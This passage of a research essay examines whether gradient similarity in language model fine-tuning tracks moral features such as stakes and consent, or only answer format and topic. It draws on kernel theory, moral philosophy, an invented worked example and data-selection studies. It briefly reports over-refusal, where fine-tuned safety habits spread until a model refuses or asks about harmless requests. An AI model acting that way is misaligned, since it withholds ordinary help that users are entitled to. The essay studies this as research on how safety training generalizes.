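# Does gradient similarity track the features that matter for safe behavior?

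## What the kernel account predicts and what is in doubt

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to give a language model habits it did not learn in earlier training, and many of those habits have to hold in situations that no example covers. For example, a company might fine-tune its assistant to ask before deleting a customer's files. A hospital might later connect the same assistant to its records system, where it can move a patient's medication from one schedule to another. No training example mentions medication, and the company wants to know whether the assistant will ask first there too.

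Kernel accounts of fine-tuning predict the change in behavior at the hospital from the similarity between two gradients, one for each situation, which anyone with access to the model can compute. If the similarity is large, the habit of asking carries over to the hospital, and if it is near zero, the habit stays limited to the files. The two situations share morally relevant features, meaning features that bear on what ought to be done: the action may do lasting harm, and the person who would suffer it has not agreed to it. They differ in topic, vocabulary and perhaps the format of the expected answer. The algebra behind the kernel account is simple and mostly uncontroversial, but researchers do not yet know which of these features the similarity tracks.

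The kernel account applies to safety training as much as to any other kind. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland points out that every alignment technique now in use looks like an existing deep learning technique with different data.

### One training step

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write θ for the whole list and f(x) for the model's output on an input x, and suppose for the moment that the output is a single number, a score for asking first. Training compares the score with a target and turns the mismatch into a loss. The loss gradient is the direction in parameter space in which an example's loss rises fastest, and training steps the other way:

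new θ = θ − η · (loss gradient at x)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. The chain rule of calculus splits the loss gradient into two factors:

loss gradient at x = e(x) · ∇f(x)

The factor e(x) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. If the loss is half the squared difference between the output and the target, e(x) equals the output minus the target, so "error" is a fair name. The factor ∇f(x) is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter, which are the gradient features of x.

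Now take a second input, x′, which the training step never touched. A small change in the parameters changes f(x′) by roughly the inner product of ∇f(x′) with that change, where an inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Putting the training step in place of "that change" gives

change in f(x′) ≈ −η · K(x′, x) · e(x), with K(x′, x) = ⟨∇f(x′), ∇f(x)⟩

The table of K for all pairs of inputs is the gradient kernel, also called the empirical neural tangent kernel. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to an infinitesimal update, and stresses that it depends on the model's current parameters.

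In an invented example, the assistant's score for asking in the file case is 0.2 and the target is 1, so the error is −0.8. η is 0.001, K between the file case and itself is 200, and K between the medication case and the file case is 50. One step then raises the score by 0.16 in the file case and by 0.04 in the medication case. If K between the two cases were zero, the medication score would not change. If it were negative, the medication score would fall, so teaching the assistant to ask about files would make it less likely to ask about medication.

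The formula describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes many. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, state that for the starting kernel to predict the whole run, each step must change the output by about the amount the inner product gives, and the gradient features must stay about the same as before training. Fine-tuning that meets both conditions is in the kernel regime. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) places regularized fine-tuning in this regime. A weaker condition is enough for some purposes. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, assumes only that the ranking of influences is stable, so the inputs an example affects most at the start are still the ones it affects most later.

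The kernel also depends on the optimizer. The formula above is for plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately. Malladi and colleagues approximate the early phase of Adam with a rule that uses only the sign of each derivative, and they prove that the corresponding kernel is the inner product of ∇f(x′) with the signs of ∇f(x). A parameter with a tiny derivative at the training example then gets as much weight as one with a huge derivative. "Gradient similarity" for the same pair of examples can therefore refer to different quantities in different studies.

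### From a score to a written answer

A language model does not output one score. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, adapt the one-step formula to this case. Write π for the model's probabilities and y for the token it should have produced at x. Then

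change in log π at x′ ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is again the error, now with one entry per token. It equals the predicted probabilities minus a list that has a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. The model computes a raw score for each token before it produces probabilities. K is now a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product between the gradient of token i's raw score at x′ and the gradient of token j's raw score at x. A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log probability. Since probabilities must sum to one, A subtracts from each token's change the average change over all tokens, weighted by the model's current probabilities at x′.

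For a whole response, the total is the sum of this expression over the positions of the trained text. The input at each position also includes the earlier words of the correct response.

Ren illustrates the formula with a network that reads handwritten digits. After a single training step on a picture of a 4, with the learning rate set high to make the effect visible, the network assigns more probability to the label "4" for that picture. It also assigns more probability to "4" for a picture of a 9, which resembles a 4, even though that label is wrong. Its predictions for a picture of a 0 barely change. If files and medication are similar in this sense, training the assistant to ask about files also makes it more likely to ask about medication, as the company hoped. By the same mechanism, the assistant may start to ask before it sorts a folder by date.

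Safety researchers call the refusal version of that side effect over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this decomposition to study over-refusal, tracking only the first token of the answer to keep the problem manageable.

Kernel similarity is also only one factor in how far behavior moves. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) extends the derivation from single tokens to the probability that a model's full answer meets some standard, such as being safe. Its formula weights each training example's influence by the kernel, then multiplies the result by a further factor, the probability of meeting the standard times the probability of failing it. If the assistant asks in half of all medication cases, this factor is 0.25. If it asks in one case in a hundred, the factor is about 0.01, and the same gradient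 similarity yields about a twenty-fifth of the change, other things equal. High similarity with no observed change in behavior therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the kernel account.

### Similarity as a product of two agreements

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies a list of activations h (the internal numbers the model computes while it reads or writes) by a table of weights W. During training, the layer receives an error signal δ, and each entry of δ measures how the loss would respond to a small increase in one of the layer's outputs. The weight linking input b to output a affects the loss only through output a, which changes in proportion to h_b, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is δₐh_b. The layer's full gradient is the table of all these products, called the outer product of δ and h.

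For two examples, the inner product of two such tables separates:

⟨gradient 1, gradient 2⟩ = ⟨δ₁, δ₂⟩ · ⟨h₁, h₂⟩

*ResRL* (2026) proves the identity for a model's output layer. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses it to save memory by multiplying the two short inner products instead of building the large gradients. Cosine similarity, which ignores length, factors the same way. So in a linear layer, the gradient similarity at a single token is the cosine similarity between the activations multiplied by the cosine similarity between the error signals. If the activations have a similarity of 0.9 and the error signals have a similarity of 0, the gradient similarity is 0.

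A change of answer format alone can cause this. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) gives the error signal at the output layer as the predicted probabilities minus the target token. Suppose the file case calls for an answer in words, with the model's probability divided between "Ask" and "Delete", and the medication case is a multiple-choice question, with the probability divided between "A" and "B". The two error signals then have their nonzero entries on different tokens, so their inner product is zero. The output layer therefore passes nothing learned in one case to the other, even if the model represents the two situations almost identically.

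Gradients can also point in nearly opposite directions when the situation is identical but the trained answers differ. If the model gives "Ask" a probability of 0.2, "Act" 0.7 and "Refuse" 0.1, the error signal is (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1) with "Ask" as the target and (0.2, −0.3, 0.1) with "Act" as the target. The activations at that position are identical because the preceding text is the same, so their agreement is 1. The cosine between the error signals is about −0.90, so the gradient similarity is also about −0.90.

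Loss gradients can therefore measure how similar two situations are to the model only after someone specifies a response to each. If a researcher pairs each situation with its natural answer and finds that dangerous situations have similar gradients, the reason may be only that dangerous situations tend to get similar answers.

Two complications in real models leave room for hope about the medication case. The first is that a model has many layers, and the similarity for the whole model is the sum of the layers' inner products. The total can therefore be nonzero even if the output layer, which represents particular tokens, contributes zero. Deeper layers might use the same internal signal for "check with the person first" whether the model goes on to write a word or a letter, and the two error signals could agree there.

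The other complication is that a response has many tokens, and every position in one response pairs with every position in the other. *AlphaToken* (2026) applies the product form token by token, which is exact. A common shortcut averages the activations and the error signals over a response first and multiplies afterwards. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) shows that this shortcut is exact only if activations and errors do not vary together from token to token. For example, if a response has two tokens, and activation and error are both 1 at one token and both −1 at the other, each averages to zero. The shortcut then gives a gradient of zero, while the true gradient is 1 + 1 = 2.

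An activation agreement of 0.9 may also mean less than it seems to, because samples with no special connection already agree fairly well. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) compared the final activations of distinct samples and found an average cosine of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, two small open models. Tomihari splits the kernel into a part that depends only on the final activations and a part that depends on how the activations respond to the parameters beneath them. If no two samples' activations have a negative inner product, the first part pushes up the trained token more than any other token, whatever the context. It does little to distinguish contexts, so a kernel that separates grave situations from trivial ones has to do so mostly through the second part.

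### Two readings of what similarity groups

The formulas hold whether a model's gradients group situations by consent or by punctuation, so none of this answers the company's question.

On what could be called the concept reading, most of the necessary learning happens in pretraining. To predict human text, a model has to predict what people do and say when someone could be hurt or has not agreed to something, and a model that does this well presumably represents harm and consent internally. If those representations drive the decision to ask before deleting files, the error signal in fine-tuning passes back through them and strengthens the link between "this could hurt someone who has not agreed" and asking. The medication case involves the same representations, so the change affects it too. Safety training would then extend to the right unseen cases without anyone having to list them.

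Some evidence supports parts of this account. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, examined the directions along which the gradient kernel varies most. In small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic), these directions line up with the features that the networks are known to use, and in the language model Gemma-3-270M they line up with interpretable features. The gradient kernel can therefore contain structure that people recognize, although the arithmetic features are very different from a concept like consent.

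*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* provides more direct evidence. Its method identifies directions in a model's activations that represent unwanted concepts and removes them during fine-tuning, which changes both the activations and the backpropagated gradients. The resulting models generalize in the intended way more often. Removing the concepts should have made little difference if fine-tuning never used them, so the experiments show that fine-tuning can use a concept that somebody has located. They do not show whether it uses the morally relevant concept when a topic or a style would reduce the training loss equally well.

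Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths take a psychological approach to studying how human-like representations affect how quickly and safely an agent learns human values. Their work gives a reason to want a model whose measure of similarity resembles ours. But it concerns representations, which supply only one of the two factors in the product form of gradient similarity.

The surface reading starts from the other half. Suppose the trained response is a polite forty-token question to the customer that names the files. One or two of those tokens determine whether the assistant asks or acts. The error signals at the other tokens concern wording, tone and layout, and they all contribute to the gradient. On this reading, the gradient mostly reflects how the answer is written and what it is about, so the medication case benefits only to the extent that it calls for similar text. Ren and Sutherland explain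 some hallucinations in a way that fits this reading. They suggest that after fine-tuning, a model may answer question A with phrases or facts from the response to question B, even though they are wrong for question A.

The crudest form of the surface reading, that influence depends on how close two inputs are as raw data, is probably false. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, tested this on linear and simple non-linear models. Distance between inputs failed to predict where fine-tuning changed behavior, but overlap between the gradients of the fine-tuning examples and those of the other inputs did predict it. The paper also proves, for a squared loss and a small number of examples, that enough overlap makes change elsewhere unavoidable, even when the parameters barely move. A defender of the surface reading can accept all of this and say that the gradients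 overlap on style and format. The proof doesn't rule this out, and the models tested were too simple to represent a view of consent, so the experiments couldn't show whether gradients overlap on that instead.

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* raises an older objection that seems to apply to the concept reading in particular. A network in the kernel regime does not develop new internal features, so a kernel model that starts from random parameters cannot learn a concept in one task and reuse it in another. Fine-tuning, however, starts from a trained model, whose gradient features already reflect whatever pretraining built. I think the objection is therefore more useful as a condition, that the concept reading can hold only for concepts whose features the model already has from pretraining.

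Fine-tuning in the kernel regime can use a feature for consent only if pretraining produced one, however many examples about consent the company adds.

A mixture of the two readings is also possible. Gradients might group situations by how much damage is possible and ignore who agreed to what, or follow concepts in the middle layers and format in the last. People tend to write about serious matters in serious language, so both readings often predict the same similarities on ordinary examples. Researchers can measure all the quantities involved, since, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) notes, an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network. The difficulty is choosing pairs of examples for which the two readings predict different similarities.

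It also matters which model the gradients come from. In kernel accounts of fine-tuning, "pretrained" means only the checkpoint (the saved set of parameters) where fine-tuning starts. Huang and colleagues start from base models, which have learned to predict text and little else. Tomihari starts reinforcement learning from a model that has already been fine-tuned. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) measures the kernel of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which its developer, Meta, had already tuned to follow instructions and refuse some requests. If harmful requests have similar gradients in such a model, the similarity may come from human text, as in the concept reading, or from earlier safety training, in which the model learned one stock refusal for all of them. Only a comparison with the base model can separate the two explanations.

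## Deciding what result would count

Suppose the company computes the gradient similarity between the file case and the medication case, with asking as the trained response in both, and gets a cosine of 0.30. The company can't tell from this number alone why the cases are similar. In both, someone who has not agreed may suffer lasting harm, but both are also polite requests in English from somebody at a desk. A researcher can answer whether the kernel tracks moral features only after naming the feature, holding the rest of the situation fixed, and deciding how large an effect has to be to matter.

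### Similar in what respect

Nelson Goodman (1972) raised this problem in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. He argued that a claim that two things are similar is incomplete, like the phrase "to the left of", until the speaker says in what respect they are similar. In his example of baggage at an airport check-in, which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A spectator may notice the bags' shape, color and make, while the pilot cares more about their weight and a passenger about who owns them and where they are going.

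Counting shared properties does not show which cases are more alike. Goodman pointed out that if any class of things counts as a property, every two things share exactly as many properties as any other two. If only three things exist, any two of them share two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. If n things exist, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes. By this count the file case has as much in common with a soup recipe as with the medication case. Weighting properties by importance would distinguish the pairs, but Goodman thought that importance varies too much with context and interest to support a fixed measure.

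Part of this complaint does not apply to a gradient kernel. Once a researcher has chosen the checkpoint, the optimizer and the responses, each pair of examples has one definite similarity, whoever compares them. The kernel therefore weights features in a fixed way, but nobody chose the weights, and they are unlabeled. Goodman also suspected that our standards of similarity come from our practice of prediction, rather than the reverse. In the kernel regime this is nearly true by definition, since two situations are similar to the extent that training on one changes the output on the other. Saying that a habit spread to the hospital case because that case was similar therefore explains little unless someone has found out which features made it similar.

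The basic tool is a contrast pair, two examples that differ in one feature of interest and otherwise match. For instance, a researcher could write a second version of the medication case in which the patient has agreed to the change. If the original has a gradient similarity of 0.30 with the file case and the new version has 0.22, the difference in consent accounts for 0.08, at least in this scenario.

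### Which features ought to count

Moral theories differ on which features a good kernel would track. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) identifies two main traditions of principled moral theory. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and the utilitarians among them by the resulting happiness, so for them consent matters only through its effects. Kantians hold that one must always treat people as ends and never merely as means, so moving a patient's medication without asking could be wrong even if it helped the patient. A utilitarian might be fairly content with a kernel that responded strongly to stakes and not at all to consent, but a Kantian would not be.

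Researchers can test a kernel without settling this dispute. The same entry distinguishes principles that explain why acts are right or wrong from principles that people should follow day to day. For example, "buy low and sell high" explains what success in the stock market is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to an investor. Similarly, a utilitarian could want an assistant to ask for consent because it would make too many mistakes if it estimated everyone's happiness case by case. Developers with different theories may therefore want the same habits. A single score for moral sensitivity would hide the difference that the utilitarian and the Kantian care about, but researchers can report separate results for stakes, consent and power. Each developer can then look up the feature that the intended habit depends on.

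### When a feature changes its bearing

Consent matters differently from case to case. Enoch (2024) writes in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* that consent typically makes an otherwise impermissible act permissible. It can also make an act less wrong without making it permissible. Someone may think that boxing harms boxers too much to be acceptable, but a punch in the ring is still far less wrong than a sucker punch because the other boxer agreed to fight.

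The same agreement may be no defence in a street fight. The Court of Appeal's *Attorney General's Reference No 6 of 1980* (1981) concerned an 18-year-old and a 17-year-old in England who agreed to settle an argument with their fists. The 17-year-old ended up with a bleeding nose and a bruised face. The trial judge told the jury that an agreed fight with reasonable force might be lawful, and the jury acquitted. The appeal judges disagreed with that direction. They accepted that consent is ordinarily a defence to assault, but held that it is not when people intend or cause actual bodily harm for no good reason. Properly conducted sports remained lawful. A bruise from a quarrel can therefore be treated differently in law from a bruise from a sport, even when both victims consented.

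Threats complicate consent further. In one of Enoch's cases, Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy unless Goodguy pays him, and Goodguy agrees. In another, Badguy threatens Goodguy, who then agrees to pay a bodyguard for protection. The threat causes both agreements, but only the one with the bodyguard is valid. An AI assistant handling Goodguy's payments might receive the same message, "yes, send the money", in both cases.

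The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that reasons in general work this way. Under this doctrine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls the holism of reasons, a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. An act's illegality usually counts against it. But if the law wrongly interferes in private life, the illegality may count in favor of the act, as a protest. Dancy concludes that moral thought does not depend on principles. His opponents reply that reasons may vary with context in a regular way that a sufficiently detailed principle could describe.

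If Dancy's opponents are right, researchers can in principle list the contexts that change how consent counts and vary them too. On Dancy's view, no finite list is guaranteed to be complete, but even then a test can show that a model's gradients follow consent across a stated range of settings.

One contrast pair shows little about whether a feature matters in general. The philosopher James Rachels compared two cases that were alike except that one was a killing and the other a letting die. He judged them equally bad and inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Shelly Kagan's objection that this inference assumes a morally relevant factor makes a difference in every pair where it alone varies. A researcher who found no effect of consent in one scenario and concluded that the kernel is insensitive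 to consent would be making the same assumption. Averaging across scenarios can also understate or hide an effect. If consent matters in only half the scenarios, the average effect is half the effect in those scenarios. If a feature counts for an act in half the scenarios and equally strongly against it in the rest, the average is zero.

### A small moral component in an invented kernel

The size of an effect is harder to interpret than it looks, because the same component of a kernel can be negligible with one training set and decisive with another. Here is an invented kernel that is simple enough to work out by hand. For any two situations,

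k = 0.8 (if the topic is the same) + 0.05 · m · m′ + 0.15 (if they are the same example)

where m is +1 for high stakes and −1 for low stakes. The last term represents everything peculiar to a single example. Topic counts for sixteen times as much as stakes, so anyone who glanced at a table of these similarities would probably conclude that the kernel groups situations by topic and ignores what is at stake.

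An output of +1 means that the assistant asks first, −1 means that it goes ahead, and every output starts at 0. Fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime and continues until the outputs on the training examples equal their targets. Each training example then has a weight, which is the total push it has given the model. To get the output on any situation, we multiply each example's weight by its similarity to that situation and add up the results. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) writes this rule as K*ᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the list of targets, K contains the similarities among the training examples, and K* contains those between training examples and new situations.

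Suppose first that the company trains on ten high-stakes examples about files (topic A), all with the target +1. Each example has a similarity of 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 1 with itself and 0.85 with each of the other nine. By symmetry all ten have the same weight w, and the output on each must be 1:

w · (1 + 9 × 0.85) = 8.65w = 1, so w ≈ 0.116

A high-stakes case in a new topic has a similarity of 0.05 with each training example, and a new low-stakes case about files has 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. The predictions are

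high stakes, new topic: 10 × 0.05 × 0.116 ≈ 0.06

low stakes, topic A: 10 × 0.75 × 0.116 ≈ 0.87

The assistant learns to ask about files even when they contain nothing important, but it barely learns to ask about medication. More examples of the same kind do not help, since twenty also give 0.06 for the new topic.

Now suppose that the company gives each example a low-stakes partner, also about files, with the target −1. The high-stakes examples have weight w and the low-stakes ones −w. A high-stakes training example has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.85 with the other nine high-stakes examples and 0.75 with the ten low-stakes ones:

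w · (1 + 9 × 0.85 − 10 × 0.75) = 1.15w = 1, so w ≈ 0.87

A high-stakes case in a new topic has a similarity of 0.05 with each high-stakes example and −0.05 with each low-stakes one. For a new low-stakes case about files the similarities are 0.75 and 0.85. So

high stakes, new topic: 10 × 0.05 × 0.87 + 10 × (−0.05) × (−0.87) ≈ 0.87

low stakes, topic A: 10 × 0.75 × 0.87 − 10 × 0.85 × 0.87 ≈ −0.87

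The kernel is unchanged, but the assistant now asks when the stakes are high, whatever the topic. The topic term enters the sum ten times with a positive weight and ten times with a negative one, so it cancels, and only the stakes term separates the two kinds of example.

With plain gradient descent and equal learning rates, training is slower, because the error shrinks at a rate proportional to the number that multiplies w, which has fallen from 8.65 to 1.15. A short run might end before the pairs have had much effect.

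The cancellation works only for features that do not vary with stakes. Add a term for answer format, 0.3 · f · f′, where f is +1 for an answer in words and −1 for a letter. Suppose that whoever wrote the pairs happened to put every high-stakes example in words and every low-stakes one in multiple choice. Then a high-stakes training example has a similarity of 1.3 with itself, 1.15 with the other high-stakes examples and 0.45 with the low-stakes ones:

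w · (1.3 + 9 × 1.15 − 10 × 0.45) = 7.15w = 1, so w ≈ 0.14

For a high-stakes case in a new topic that calls for a letter, the similarity is 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.25 with each high-stakes example and +0.25 with each low-stakes one:

high stakes, new topic, other format: 10 × (−0.25) × 0.14 − 10 × 0.25 × 0.14 ≈ −0.70

The assistant goes ahead without asking in a high-stakes case because the question is multiple choice. If the new case calls for an answer in words, the prediction is 0.98, so an evaluation that kept the training format would make the fine-tuning look very successful.

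Writing five of the ten pairs in words and the other five as multiple choice fixes this. The result is a small crossed design, a set of examples in which each feature varies independently of the others. The format term then cancels as the topic term did, w returns to 0.87, and the prediction for high stakes in a new topic is 0.87 in either format.

When a feature's effect on the right response depends on another feature, the kernel needs a term for their combination, even if the training set crosses the two features. Suppose the right response to an illegal act in a protest is the opposite of the right response in ordinary settings, and the kernel has only one term for illegality and another for setting. If all four combinations of legality and setting are equally common in the training set, both terms cancel and the prediction for a new case is 0, however many examples there are. With an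 added combination term of 0.05 and twenty examples, the prediction has the right sign and a size of 0.87.

Whether a habit will reach the right cases depends on the number of training examples as well as the share of the kernel that comes from stakes. If the stakes term has size s and the training set contains N examples in matched pairs, the prediction for a new topic is sN / (sN + 0.15). When s is 0.05, twenty examples give a prediction of about 0.87. When s is 0.0001, it takes 1,500 examples to reach 0.5, and in a real model some other feature would probably match stakes by chance and have a much larger effect than such a small term. A report of a negative result should therefore give the smallest component the measurement could have detected, and the number of pairs the developer would need if the true component were just below that limit.

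### Human similarity judgments as a kernel

Wynn and colleagues ran experiments in which the similarity table was an input they could swap. They used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, from the "Justice" part of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments. Twenty people rated every action from 0 to 100 on each of ten values, including morality, fairness, honesty, compassion and loyalty. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, giving more than twenty judgments for each of the 1,225 pairs.

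The researchers then built similarity tables from twenty models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and the researchers computed similarities from the distances between these lists. The other four were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4, which the researchers prompted to rate how related two actions are. A simple learner used each table as its fixed kernel. It trained for 1,000 rounds on half of the 50 actions. In each round it chose among ten of them and received a noisy version of the human rating as its reward. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further learning. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each table.

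None of the tables was very close to the human one. The rank correlation between a model's similarities and people's ranged from 0.06 for Doc2Vec, an old embedding model, to 0.40 for GPT-4. But the closer a table was to the human one, the better its learner did on the unseen actions. For morality, the correlation between closeness and average reward was 0.63. Difficulty was the only one of the ten values for which closer tables gave no significant advantage on unseen actions. The researchers suspect that how hard an action seems depends too much on the person.

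Errors in similarity matter most between trained and unseen actions. When Wynn and colleagues measured closeness on those pairs alone, the correlation with reward on unseen actions rose to 0.77 for morality and was between 0.50 and 0.77 for every value except difficulty. When they used only pairs within the training half, the correlation was just 0.27 to 0.54. Their theory predicts this difference, which also appears with the invented kernel. In the first training set, raising the similarity to the new topic by 0.05 doubles the prediction, from 0.058 to 0.116, while raising the similarity among different training examples by 0.05 changes it only to 0.055. Researchers with a limited budget should therefore measure gradient similarity between training examples and the unseen cases they care about, even if they have to leave other pairs unmeasured.

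Correlations across twenty models could reflect something else that better models have in common. Two further experiments reduce this worry. In one, the researchers moved each embedding model's similarity table step by step toward the human table, and performance improved for every model. In the other, they gradually corrupted a perfect table in a simulation with made-up morality scores. Beyond a certain amount of corruption, the learner did worse than a baseline that used no similarities.

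The control experiment bears most directly on the dispute between the concept reading and the surface reading. The researchers replaced the moral rating with the number of characters in the description, and built a second table in which actions were similar if their descriptions were about equally long. When learning to prefer long descriptions, the learner with the length table earned an average reward of 80, against 70 for the learner with the human table. When the reward was morality, the learner with the human table did much better. On unseen actions, it made about 18 choices with a morality score below 50, against 438 for the learner with the length table.

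However, when length was the reward, the length table did slightly worse than the human table on unseen actions, averaging 44 against the human table's 48. The researchers found that its performance depended heavily on how the actions were split in half, and that it usually equaled or beat the human table in other splits. With only 25 actions in each half, a kernel built from the feature that determines the reward can fail to generalize by chance. A study of gradients with a few dozen scenarios would face the same risk.

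The experiments do not show which kind of similarity mattered. People rated how similar two actions were without being told in what respect to compare them, and the prompt for the GPT models was just as general. The set of actions also did not vary moral features independently of wording. By my count, 23 of the 50 descriptions begin with "Demand" or "Refuse", and many of those describe somebody being unreasonable. Grouping actions by their first word might have done fairly well, and a control for length does not rule this out.

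Wynn and colleagues worked with embeddings and ratings, and their learners never updated a language model's parameters. A model could rate actions much as people do and still have gradients that group the actions by answer format. Their results therefore give good reason to want a kernel that resembles human similarity judgments, but no evidence that fine-tuning a language model uses one.

### Results that would separate the two readings

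These are the main results that researchers might get, with their bearing on the concept reading and the surface reading:

- In a crossed design with the same trained response throughout, gradients are more similar when stakes match, even between different topics and formats. This supports the concept reading for stakes and weakens the surface reading. It leaves consent and power undecided.
- The effect of stakes disappears once wording, topic and format no longer vary with stakes. This supports the surface reading and weakens the concept reading, provided that the measurement could have detected a small component.
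- The effect is present in a model with safety training but absent from its base model. This weakens the concept reading, which credits pretraining, although a developer could still make use of the effect.
- Dangerous requests have similar gradients when each comes with its usual answer. Both readings remain undecided, because the answers are similar too.
- The effect of consent averages out to zero over many settings. Both readings remain undecided until researchers look at the settings separately.
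- After fine-tuning on crossed pairs, the habit reaches new topics in both formats by about the predicted amount. This supports the concept reading. If the habit spreads although the kernel predicted no change, the result counts against the kernel account itself and favors neither reading.
- Fine-tuning on one-sided examples, or on pairs in which format matches stakes, fails to spread the habit. Both readings remain undecided, since the invented kernel gave 0.06 and −0.70 in these conditions despite its stakes term.

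## Separating content from answer format, topic and style

Most of the direct evidence about what gradients group together comes from work on selecting fine-tuning data. A developer has several hundred thousand examples and wants the few percent that will most improve one skill. If the kernel account is right, the developer can take a few samples of the skill, rank every example by how similar its gradient is to the samples' gradients, and keep the highest-ranked ones. This works reasonably well, but researchers disagree about why, and their explanations divide roughly into the concept reading and the surface reading.

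### Reasoning skills or answer formats

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method for this, which has the same name. The user first fine-tunes a model briefly on a random 5% of the examples, saving four checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the user computes the cosine similarity between the update that Adam would make on a candidate example and the average loss gradient on samples of the target skill. The user then adds up each candidate's similarities over the checkpoints and trains on the 5% with the highest totals. Llama-2-7B scored 2.6 to 3.7 points higher on three target benchmarks when trained on this 5% than when trained on a random 5%.

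The short run was necessary. When Xia and colleagues instead took gradients from the original pretrained model, the selected examples did hardly better than random ones, with average scores of 46.2 and 46.0. This may be partly because this version had to leave out Adam's rescaling. The researchers also suspect that gradient features change a lot at the start of instruction tuning. If so, the kernel of a raw base model is a poor guide to instruction tuning, whichever examples it groups together.

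Xia and colleagues concluded that their method, LESS, "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples that use the same kind of reasoning. Their main example is a question in Bengali about when Bengal was divided. Searches by shared words and by similar activations returned Bengali texts from unrelated tasks (filling in a missing word and classifying a hateful post). LESS returned an English question about when researchers first demonstrated a quantum computer. The language and topic are different, but both questions come with a passage to read, and both answers are years (1905 and 1998). A method that matched only the format of the answer could have made the same choice.

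Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, had already found that format has a large effect on gradient similarity. They fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model, to answer "True" or "False" depending on whether one sentence follows from another. They then shuffled the labels, so that the answers kept their format but had nothing to do with the sentences. The cosine between the gradients on the shuffled and real data was nearly 1 at the start of fine-tuning and had fallen to about 0.2 after 400 steps. By step 300, the model had learned the format so thoroughly that it answered 90% of ordinary trivia questions with "True" or "False".

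The near-perfect agreement at the start is less surprising if the model gives almost no probability to either word before fine-tuning. The error signal for ("True", "False") is then about (−1, 0) when the label is "True" and (0, −1) when it is "False". In a batch with equally many of each, the average is (−0.5, −0.5) regardless of which examples have which label, so shuffling the labels hardly matters. The content affects only which examples get which error signal, and averaging over the batch mostly hides that. Wang and colleagues also compared a dataset with a shuffled copy of itself, whereas LESS depends on similarity between different datasets.

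Ordinary benchmarks cannot settle the dispute because their formats vary along with their content. The three targets for LESS were MMLU, which has exam questions answered with a letter; TydiQA, where the answer is a short span from a passage; and BBH, which has puzzles that require written reasoning. An example that exercises the skill a benchmark tests will usually share the benchmark's format too. Xia and colleagues noticed that LESS selected most of its MMLU examples from one collection, FLAN V2, and found this intuitive because MMLU is mostly multiple choice. The examples selected for MMLU were also about a seventh as long as randomly chosen ones, while those selected for BBH were about the same length.

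### Five benchmarks in seven formats

In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated format from content by rewriting questions from five benchmarks in each of seven answer formats. The benchmarks cover trivia (TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), grade-school math (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge) and predicting the output of code (CRUXEval). The formats fall into three classes: judgments (True/False or Yes/No), multiple choice with four options (labeled A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d), and JSON, a notation for structured data. This gave 35 datasets, and the researchers used 64 examples from each.

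For each example, they computed the loss gradient on the answer alone, averaged over its tokens. They left out the tables that turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token scores at the output, so shared answer tokens could not create similarity through them. They compressed each gradient to 16,384 numbers with a random projection that preserves inner products on average. The raw similarity of two datasets is the mean cosine over all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of examples.

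Raw values are hard to compare because some datasets have much noisier gradients than others. Suppose each example's gradient consists of a direction common to its dataset plus noise that is independent from one example to the next. The noise lowers the similarity between datasets, and it also lowers the similarity among examples of the same dataset, which Kim and colleagues call coherence. They therefore divide the one by the other:

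corrected similarity = raw similarity / √(coherence of A × coherence of B)

For example, if the raw similarity is 0.08 and both datasets have a coherence of 0.2, the corrected similarity is 0.08 / √(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.4. If both coherences were 0.8, the same raw value would give only 0.1.

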